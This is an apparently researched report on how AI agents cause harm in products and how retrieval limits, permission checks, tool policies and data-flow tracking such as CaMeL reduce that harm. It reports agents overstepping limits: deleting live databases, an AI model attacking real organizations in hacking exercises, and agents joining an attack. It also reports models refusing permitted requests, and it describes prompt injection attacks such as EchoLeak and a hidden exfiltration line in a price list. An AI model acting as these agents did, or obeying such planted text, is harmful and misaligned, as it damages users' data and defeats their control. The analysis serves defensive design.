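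For all five models, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection and similar attacks, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was only one point. Attackers were most successful when the user had installed a component the attacker controlled, such as a mail server that secretly adds a recipient to every message. The attack then works if the agent simply uses the tool as its description directs.

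The rates for injected text are low partly because of the choice of attacks. Twelve of these replications rebuild published exploits, which developers have had time to prepare for, and these caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a model to write attacks and improve them whenever they failed. Those attacks succeeded in 20.0% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 84.4% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

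ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 (89%) of its 108 replications, counting a replication as reproduced if a single session ended in harm. The five current models reproduced 57 (53%) in the main runs, and the difference between incident and control was statistically significant in 32. Of the 51 they did not reproduce, older or weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini reproduced 23 without changes to the replication. Another 16 reproduced after repairs that gave the agent more turns, removed an element that the report lacked, or restored a detail of the product. In several exploits, that detail was a chat window that loads an image in the agent's reply, which sends data to the attacker without a click. The controls received the same repairs. The total of 96 is good evidence that most of these reports describe something that can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often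 it would happen with a current model.

### Why the 2% for models is misleading

Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, compared with 18% for root causes and 2% for models. They conclude that whether a mistake happens again has much more to do with the environment and the task than with the model.

All five models caused harm at least once in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51, so the results vary much more between replications than between models. The 2% describes only that difference in variation, not the share of harm that a better model would prevent.

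A rough calculation shows that model choice can explain little of the variance in harm even when switching models would prevent much of it. The models' overall harm rates (18%, 25%, 19%, 31% and 33%) have a variance of about 0.004. If every replication were all or nothing, with harm in a quarter of cases, the total variance would be 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The models' share would then be about 2%, which matches the published figure. Yet switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6-luna would have prevented nearly half of DeepSeek's harm. If a sixth model never caused harm, adopting it would prevent all of the harm, but the models' share of the variance would rise only to about 7% on the same calculation.

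The columns are also alike partly because the five models are recent and of broadly similar strength. They would have differed more if the calculation had included the 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated. One of those incidents is the transfer of $441,000 from an agent's crypto wallet, which Llama-3.1-8B repeated and none of the five did. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it ran, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same replications. The 95% interval for its rate is 9% to 18%, so its lead over the best of the five could be chance. It also missed 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

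The 75% also doesn't measure what safeguards can do, because the replications differ in task, tools, permissions and hazard all at once. One might involve a mistaken crypto payment and another a wiped database. Some of the variation also comes from the rebuilding. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets had similar overall harm rates, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome, repeated or not, in both versions.

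### Studies that vary the harness

ROGUE-AI ran its models in a single *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Several other studies varied both the harness and the model, and their results depend heavily on what they compared.

Yao and colleagues found attack success rates from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in the same harness, and from 73.7% to 94.4% across six harnesses running the same model. The wider range across models suggests that the model matters more, but the harness might have made a larger difference with a less vulnerable model. The model used in all six harnesses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the most vulnerable of the 15, and *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of harness affects stronger models more than weaker ones.

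Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, got nearly the opposite result with no attacker present. They gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something the user had not authorized, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The largest gap between models in the same harness was smaller, at 15.9 percentage points. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses, so its caution seems to have interfered little with the work, although its rates leave out runs that timed out.

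Neither pattern is universal. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the harness could change the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold. In *V³AST-Bench*, two models in the same harness did equally well on the ordinary versions of its tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 points. The shares can also change with the sample. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which studied coding ability rather than safety, attributed 53% of the variance to models across all its runs, but 81% when it kept only models and harnesses that appeared in several combinations.

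The model may matter most when someone has written text to trick it, while the harness may matter more when the danger is ordinary overreach. ROGUE-AI's results fit the first claim, since the models it tested differed most clearly on untrusted instructions.

Real incidents in a fixed environment also show how much the choice of model can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 79 runs of other models.

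Anthropic had similar incidents in exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. When Anthropic recreated elements of them in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on the real internet is uncertain. Such statements aren't much reassurance, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

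Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation would have prevented the harm with any of these models, while a better model without isolation would only have reduced it.

### What reduced the harm

One remedy is to remove the hazard, as the matched controls did. In those controls, the same models caused harm on the same tasks in at most 1% of sessions. For the Replit agent, removing the hazard would mean giving the tests their own database.

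A partial replication of a larger incident tested both a configuration change and a written rule. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security evaluations used a message board that one of them had opened, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because their decryption key had gone to someone else. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the same line listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The prompt in that run also included a sentence about scoring, so the rate isn't directly comparable, but the rule clearly didn't prevent posting.

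Some hazards can't be removed, because an assistant has to work in a long inbox or a live account. For these, Wang and colleagues tried warnings. They took the replications that each model had repeated most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output:

| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
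| User's message restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note states the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit case, the last kind of note is a warning that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note, which only added text, barely helped, so the warning's content made the difference. But the researchers knew exactly which hazard to describe. A product can include such warnings only for dangers its builder has foreseen, for instance by having a database tool report that it is connected to the live site. The warning is part of the surrounding system but works by influencing the model, so the same text nearly eliminated harm with one model and left more than half of it with another.

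To see why the agents went wrong, Wang and colleagues rewound 208 harmful sessions to the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several edits. The repeats are necessary because agents sometimes do better on a second try even when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a collection of failures in which rerunning the agent without changes fixed 6.9% of cases. Only 14 of the 208 sessions were rare slips of this sort.

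In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by at least half. The most common such edits were removing the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it (63 sessions), and adding a warning that worked whether it came early or late (53 sessions). The success of these warnings suggests that the agent had not noticed the danger. In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step again even with the warning in plain view. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of these, and a better warning is probably the wrong remedy for those two models.

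About half of the replications also ran with safeguards from the original report or from the vendor's fix. Pooled over the five models, the results were:

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Tool-layer checks, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where data came from | 0 of 141 |
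| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |

These safeguards ran on different replications, so the table isn't an exact ranking. They also had the advantage of hindsight, and rephrased attacks weakened some of the checks. But most of the failures of instructions (21 of 26) came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the tool-layer checks held up about equally well with all five models, as one would expect of rules in code.

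Whether a check prevents harm can depend on its details. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when software checked a fingerprint of the description at every call.

GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks when a simulated user had to confirm its actions, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking. Wang and colleagues think it probably waited at the confirmation, or the user declined a step that the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 with confirmation and 154 of 234 without. These figures also pool different replications, so they don't show that confirmation helps models complete tasks.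 The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, and real people are less reliable.

### From the rebuilt incidents to real products

When a report leaves out details, Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with neutral defaults, which may omit what caused the agent's harmful behavior. They suspect this happened in 7 of the 12 replications that never reproduced the incident, all of them involving destructive actions or cloud operations, and they stress that a failed replication doesn't prove a report false. Seven of the successful replications lacked a control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so part of their measured effect may come from something else.

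The harm rates also come from simulated environments and from incidents that somebody chose to publicize, so they aren't estimates of the risk in any product. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues ran ten replications of destructive actions in two shipped coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol. Each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. In the study's own harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 4 of 30 sessions and GPT-5.6-sol in 3 of 30.

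All the harm in the shipped products came from one incident. Apple's iCloud had moved the contents of some files to its servers and left empty placeholders on the user's computer. In every session with both products, the agents copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. The products' totals were similar to those in the study's harness, which suggests that the harness didn't distort the results much, at least for this kind of task. But the products ran unattended, with their approval prompts skipped, so no user had the chance to refuse an action.

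## How can a product limit what the model reads?

In the rebuilt incidents, removing a hazard worked better than warning the model about it. For a confidential or hostile document, removing the hazard means having the software that fetches documents keep it out of the prompt.

### From a folder of files to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software splits each document into passages, because a whole handbook would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. Its passages are about 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each starts with its section heading. Neighbouring passages overlap by 100 tokens, so a rule that falls on a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them.

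A small model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 here) that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The index stores these embeddings along with details such as the department and the document's version. When a student asks a question, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the search returns the passages with the closest embeddings. Other products match keywords or combine both methods.

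The closest passages often repeat one another. Carolina Guide therefore takes the top 20 and picks ten of them one at a time, each time choosing the passage with the highest value of

0.7 × similarity to the question − 0.3 × similarity to the closest passage already picked

The software pastes these passages into the prompt with the question. In a test on 16 policy documents, the top-ranked passage was relevant for 89 of 90 questions. A company's index may be thousands of times larger, and its documents will be meant for different readers, but the ranking formula doesn't take into account who is asking.

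### Three places to check permission

Suppose the wholesaler's shared index includes the salary file, and the buyer innocently asks how much her department spends on staff. The salary file is probably the best match. The builder can check her permissions first and search only the passages she may read. Alternatively, the builder can search everything and remove the forbidden passages after ranking, or put every passage the search finds in the prompt and tell the model not to reveal salaries.

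| | Check before the search | Check after ranking | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the salary text gets | It stays in the index | It reaches the ranking software | It reaches the model |
| Likely problem for the buyer | Few, if the labels are right | Too few passages left to answer from | Needless refusals |
| What a leak requires | A wrong label or a faulty search filter | A wrong label or a faulty filter after the search | One bad answer from the model |

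Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested permission checks on 300 synthetic documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams. They ran 300 searches in which a member of one team asked for another team's material. Without a check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage. This is unsurprising because the searches asked for such passages, but it confirms that ranking by relevance offers no protection. With the check, no search returned a forbidden passage. Another 90 prompts that tried tricks such as impersonating someone with more authority also failed to retrieve any, because the check depends on the user's identity and not on the wording of the prompt. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

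Checking permissions only after the search can leave few or no useful results. In a separate test, Arceo and Narsing measured how many of the relevant, permitted passages appeared in the top five. All of them did when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% did when it held 50,000. The share falls because forbidden passages take the places of permitted ones before the check removes them. If the buyer may read 1% of the index, and forbidden passages match her question as well as permitted ones, about four in five searches that fetch 20 passages will return nothing she may read.

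Late filtering, which removes unauthorized text only after the search, also lets that text out of the database. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a study in which this method exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries, whereas Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with it. The cited study probably counts text that reaches any software after the search, while Arceo and Narsing probably count only text that survives the filter. Text exposed before filtering matters if an outside company's model ranks the results, or if intermediate results end up in a log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls late filtering "insufficient alone" and uses it as a second check after a filtered search, with a separate index for the most sensitive documents.

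The database is a good place for the first check because its rules apply to every query, while a filter in the application has to be included correctly in each one. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in an application's filter, and 2 of 1,000 queries leaked data. None leaked when the database filtered the rows. The leak rate depends on the simulated bugs, so it is not a good estimate of how often real products leak.

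### When the model is the permission check

An instruction to keep salaries secret may work when the buyer asks for her manager's pay but fail when she asks who in the department costs the most. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that had to respect users' roles when answering questions from databases. Models that leaked less tended to refuse too much, while those that answered more freely risked revealing forbidden data. A separate AI filter has similar problems. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for one that enforces roles during retrieval, and says this is not yet good enough to deploy.

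Agents make the problem harder because the model also chooses which records to open. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave current models business tools that would open any record, and left the models to find and follow the company's rules. In one task, an agent must pay an invoice to a new recipient, but may open the recipient's bank details only after confirming that someone has verified the recipient. Each of the 100 tasks has two versions with the same request. A record elsewhere in the system makes the request permissible in one version and forbidden in the other. To pass, a model must complete the permitted work and break no rule in either version.

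The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they failed in opposite ways. Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden versions. Astra broke a rule in 7.7% of those versions, but refused or put off 31.8% of the permitted requests. Across all 11 model configurations, 78.3% of violations in the forbidden versions were premature reads. The agent often refused the request afterward, so a test of the final answer alone would have missed these reads.

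These scores are probably lower than models would get on typical office work, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to decide which tasks to keep. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before testing any model on it. On the 12 tasks in that set that restricted reading, four models scored between 30.6% and 86.1%. When the prompt named the conditions to check, without saying whether they held, all four scored at least 97%. So the models could apply the rules but often failed to look for them in time. Better models should improve on this, and GPT 6.2 Astra already scores nearly twice as high as GPT 6 Astra on the main set. But a builder who can list the conditions in a prompt can often make the code that opens the record check them, and that check would work with any model.

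A model cannot apply permissions it has no way of finding out. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorized and one unauthorized. When the models received no information about permissions, they could not tell the two requests apart, and they carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. With that information, they refused more of the unauthorized requests but still failed to complete many authorized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 60.0% of the authorized requests.

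### Stale permissions and summaries

Checks in the index rely on copies of each file's permissions, which can go out of date. Suppose the head of HR discovers at noon that everyone can open the salary file, and locks it. If the index copies permissions from the file server every midnight, the buyer can still get salaries from the assistant all afternoon. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured a delay of only 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its entry in a separate search database, and no delay when a single transaction updated both. A nightly copy would cause a much longer delay. Arceo and Narsing's finding of zero leakage doesn't rule out this problem, because their design assumes that a document's ownership label never changes.

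Once the search has narrowed the index to ten passages, the software can check their current permissions on the file server with little extra work. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues for a fresh check at every retrieval instead of one at the start of a task. Saved conversations also need a fresh check, because someone who has moved from HR to purchasing may still have salary figures in an old chat that the product feeds back to the model.

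A summary can lose its source's access restrictions. If the head of HR asks for a summary of the pay review and the assistant saves it to shared memory, the summary is a new document that may not have the pay review's restrictions. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes that software attach a list of permitted readers to each item and carry it over to anything made from that item. If a summary draws on several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the summary. The average pay of a two-person team would stay within HR, as it should, because either member could use it to work out the other's salary. To publish a company-wide average, someone in HR would have to approve it explicitly. If the product can't identify everyone in a conversation, the model gets only public items.

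Liu tested a search restricted by permissions on 10,000 simulated histories of group conversations. None of 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden item, whereas 82% did when the search ignored permissions. The restricted search also found more of the material people were allowed to see, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Forbidden items are guaranteed to stay out only if the product identifies people correctly and checks permissions on everything it passes from memory to the model.

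### Copilot and the confidential emails

A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organization's emails and files, showed in early 2026 how easily a check can miss some of the places a model reads from. Administrators can label emails confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat still summarized labelled emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders, though not from their inboxes. Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* says that the customers' labels and policies were set correctly and Microsoft had not disclosed how many organizations the bug affected. A notice to workers in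 England's National Health Service gave the cause as a "code issue", according to a BBC account carried by the broadcaster Ada Derana.

The news site DIGIT reports that Microsoft told the BBC the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. That's plausible, since people may read their own drafts. But the policy was meant to restrict which texts the assistant may process, even when its user may open them. An organization can have good reasons to apply such a restriction to legal advice or patient records. A better model would not have helped, because the surrounding software supplied the emails and the user had asked for a summary. Putting a labelled dummy email in every folder and asking Copilot about it would probably have exposed the bug.

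### Documents the user may open but should not trust

A permission check doesn't block hostile text in documents that the user is allowed to open, such as the supplier's price list. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes this weakness. When an assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add hostile text by sending an email.

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single crafted email could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the recipient clicking on anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its protection against suspicious links. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*,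 attributes such attacks to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

A product can keep untrusted text from the model by limiting what it retrieves. A Microsoft notice to administrators describes policies that exclude external emails from the material Copilot uses for its answers, but the assistant can then no longer answer questions about what a supplier wrote. A builder could instead avoid putting outside emails and confidential files in the same prompt, or limit what the assistant can do after reading them. A model that better resists malicious instructions would also help, though an attacker can keep trying new wording.

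Excluding emails also leaves other routes open. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) recorded another flaw in June 2026. Attackers could combine prompt injection with ordinary web security flaws and use crafted web addresses to steal emails and authentication codes. The security firm Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched this one too.

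A planted document can do harm without containing any instructions. Someone who can edit the wholesaler's internal wiki could add a page called "How to pay our pallet supplier" with their own bank details. The page would rank high because it closely matches the question staff ask. A model could detect the fraud only if it also saw a source with the right account number.

Genuine but outdated documents cause similar problems. Suppose the pallet contract originally required 30 days' notice, and an amendment raised this to 90. The two clauses are almost identical, so the search will give them almost the same similarity score. A good model can pick the right clause if the prompt includes both with their dates. But if the search returns only the old clause, even a model that interprets it correctly will give the buyer the wrong answer.

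### Rules for sources and checks on answers

Builders have several ways to limit which sources the model uses and to catch answers without support. Code can enforce part of each:

| Measure | What code can enforce | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Every passage shows its origin and date | Whether the model treats an outside email with suspicion |
| A separate index for each customer | No search crosses from one customer to another | Permissions among one customer's staff |
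| Approved sources | Only listed sites or published documents enter the index | Whether those sources are right and up to date |
| Citation checks | The cited passage exists and was in the prompt | Whether it supports the answer |
| Abstaining | No answer if every passage scores below a threshold | Whether a similar passage contains the answer |

Separate indexes are the strongest of these measures. If the software firm that built the wholesaler's assistant gives each customer its own index, a faulty filter in the wholesaler's search can't return another company's contracts. But the firm must then copy any document that several customers need into each of their indexes and keep every copy up to date. Within one company, keeping a separate index for every combination of departments would quickly become unwieldy.

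Carolina Guide combines several of the other measures. Only a department's own administrators can publish its policies, and drafts never enter the search. Every substantive answer needs at least one citation. The software copies citation details from the stored record, so the model can't invent a document title. If no passage reaches a similarity of 0.15, the assistant refuses and refers the student to a human advisor. That threshold is low, so it mainly catches questions unrelated to the documents. The assistant also refuses some topics, such as personal course recommendations. On 30 test questions, it refused 86% of those it should have refused and answered 93% of the harmless ones, but these rates are rough because the test was so small.

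Telling the model to answer only from the documents is much weaker than a threshold. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested models with that instruction and five random passages, which should have left them unable to answer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly from memory, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A better model largely fixes this problem. With a less capable one, an answer can come from memory even when the screen lists sources beside it.

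### Harmless documents and harmful answers

In their main experiment, An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. With the passages, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the share changed markedly for eight of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe in both conditions.

The passages were mostly harmless. Only 5.3% of the sets contained material that two AI judges considered unsafe, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from the other sets. When the model received only safe passages, 7.9% of its answers were still unsafe, so screening the documents would have removed little of the increase. In some answers, models put harmless information to harmful use. One used a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other answers, models added dangerous details from memory.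 An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarizing sources because it mostly uses questions without documents.

Follow-up studies in 2026 only partly agree with An and colleagues. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 questions, separating documents that contain the harmful answer from documents that only share its topic. The models gave the correct harmful answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions without documents, and to between 41% and 91% with a document that contained it. On-topic documents without the answer clearly increased unsafe responses in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and random documents made all five safer. By these results, the choice of documents matters more than An and colleagues suggest.

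Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a broader effect when agents fetched web pages. They scored answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The average over eight open models rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised it to 2.25. Irrelevant pages, fetched with the same kind of prompt, gave 1.72, so the rise was not due to the wording of the request or the act of fetching. The prompts told the models to base their answers on the page, which may partly explain why the effect was broader than in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

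Warning pages had a much smaller effect on the better-protected commercial models. The effect was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though it was 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that better training can nearly remove the effect, but none of the three studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

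Nawal and colleagues found that changing the order of events helped somewhat with the weaker models. When the agent fetched the page for a neutral request and received the harmful question only later, the average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44. Summarizing the page still left the score 0.58 points above the level without retrieval. Returning only the passages that best matched the question, as an ordinary document search does, left it 0.88 points above that level, so it removed essentially none of the effect.

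## How can a product limit what the model does?

Even if a product controls retrieval carefully, some hostile or misleading text will reach the model, and the model will sometimes act on it. The builder's software carries out every action the model requests, so it can refuse an action, limit the damage, or keep a way to undo the action.

### Tools, keys and workspaces

Least privilege applies to actions as well as documents. The wholesaler's assistant only has to search files and send email, so the builder can leave out tools that delete messages, create forwarding rules or run commands. Within a tool, the builder can list the allowed actions and have the software refuse everything else. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because the builder has to think of every harmful action in advance.

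An agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that other systems accept from it, can give it more power than its tools do. In April 2026, an agent doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete the live database and the backups, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026). A builder can guard against this by keeping keys out of everything the agent reads. For example, the wholesaler's mail software can hold the key to the mail server, while the agent only gives that software emails to send.

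Test and live systems need separate credentials. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. If the model's password had worked only on the test database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

Coding agents usually have to run commands, so many builders give them an isolated workspace, or sandbox, with a copy of the files on a restricted machine. The agent can delete anything there, and a person or a program decides which changes to copy back. Isolation contains accidents, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access it allows. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an injected instruction can still make the agent email sensitive data if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

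Caps and backups limit the loss when other safeguards fail. If an agent's spending is capped at $200 a day and someone checks the account every week, the agent can waste at most $1,400 before anyone notices. Backups protect against deletion only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them and the copies are complete. In the case Antipov describes, the backups restored only part of the data.

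### A policy for the email tool

For the wholesaler, a workable email policy might look like this:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Sender | An employee with a current login, who made the request |
| Actions | Write and send; no deleting and no forwarding rules |
| Recipients | At most five. Colleagues are allowed. Suppliers on the purchasing department's contact list need the employee's approval. The software rejects all other addresses |
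| Attachments | At most two files. Colleagues get only files they may already open, and suppliers only files that staff have marked for sharing |
| Limits | 20 emails an hour; a third identical email stops the session |
| Delay | Approved emails to suppliers wait ten minutes, and the employee can cancel them |
| If the check can't run | No email goes out |

These rules largely overlap with the six groups that *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) lists for agent policies: the caller's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target, the frequency, and the person the agent acts for.

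The buyer's request produces a tool call with her manager's address, one sentence about the notice period and no attachment. Her login is current, the action is on the list, the manager is a colleague, and this is her second email that hour, so the software sends the email without asking her anything.

The line hidden in the price list produces a call with an outside address and the full contract attached. The call passes the sender, action and frequency rules because it comes from the buyer's session. It fails the recipient rule because the address is not on the contact list, and it fails the attachment rule because nobody marked the contract for sharing. The software rejects the call and logs both reasons, which helps staff find the price list that caused it.

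A cleverer attacker could stay within most of the rules. Suppose the hidden line instead asks the assistant to tell the pallet supplier's sales office what a rival supplier charges. The sales office is on the contact list and the email needs no attachment, so only the buyer's approval step could stop it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found the same weakness when it tested permission limits on 609 combinations of a task and an attack. In 14 of the 18 cases where the limits failed, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. The limits also reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.

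### Tracking where data came from

To stop the email about the rival's prices, the software has to know where the prices and the address came from. *Data-flow tracking* labels each piece of data and, as with the reader lists that Liu proposed for shared memory, carries the label over to anything made from it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is how far the software trusts its source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

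(R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

where R₁ ∩ R₂ is the set of people who may read both pieces.

An email rule can then require that every recipient is in R and that the address comes from a trusted source. Only purchasing staff are in R for the rival's price list, so the software won't send its contents to the pallet supplier. It also won't send private data to any address that came from the hidden line. The buyer's manager can still receive a comparison of both price lists, because the manager works in purchasing and the address comes from the staff directory.

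The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, it divides the work between two models. A planner sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes the whole plan as a program. For the buyer's request, a simplified plan would be:

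```
contract = search_documents("pallet supplier contract")
notice = ask_reader(contract, "What is the notice period?")
send_email(to=manager_of(user), body=notice)
```

A second model, the reader, examines the documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value and checks the policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in a document can make the reader return the wrong notice period, but it can't add a line to the program that emails the contract elsewhere. The labels matter when the program takes an address from a document, as when the buyer asks the assistant to reply to the contact named in the price list.

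CaMeL's policies check each call without regard to what came before, a limitation described in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The wholesaler's limit of 20 emails an hour therefore needs a separate count.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most studies of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. Tallam and Miller quote an early figure for CaMeL of 67% of tasks completed. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results by setting. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting, and one attack in 963 succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half the tasks in three settings and 1.4% of those in travel. The choice of model affected how many tasks CaMeL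 completed far more than how many attacks succeeded.

Those models are from 2025. Tests published in 2026 still find almost complete protection, but at very different costs:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in a new test by *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | SecureClaw's own system completed 61%, with few successful attacks |
| SPA | 0 of 949 | 29% | 53% without tracking, with 4 successful attacks |
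| APPA, on simulated company tasks | 0 of 600 | 88% to 90% | 90% to 92.5% without enforcement, with 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeding |

The most discouraging result is for *SPA* (2026), where tracking stopped only four more attacks, all in banking, because SPA already made its plan before reading any documents. Tracking also lowered task completion by 24 points. The checks ended about 53% of the runs, typically because the plan passed text from an untrusted source to a more sensitive tool. The CaMeL result in *SecureClaw* (2026) comes from an adapted copy of the released code, so the adaptation may account for part of the loss.

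Labels tend to spread, because once an agent has read a confidential file, everything it produces afterward may count as confidential, even a lunch invitation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in groups of agents working on thousands of random tasks. The labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to whoever needed it, or when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But even the best arrangement left many steps marked as sensitive, so the product also needs a safe way to remove labels.

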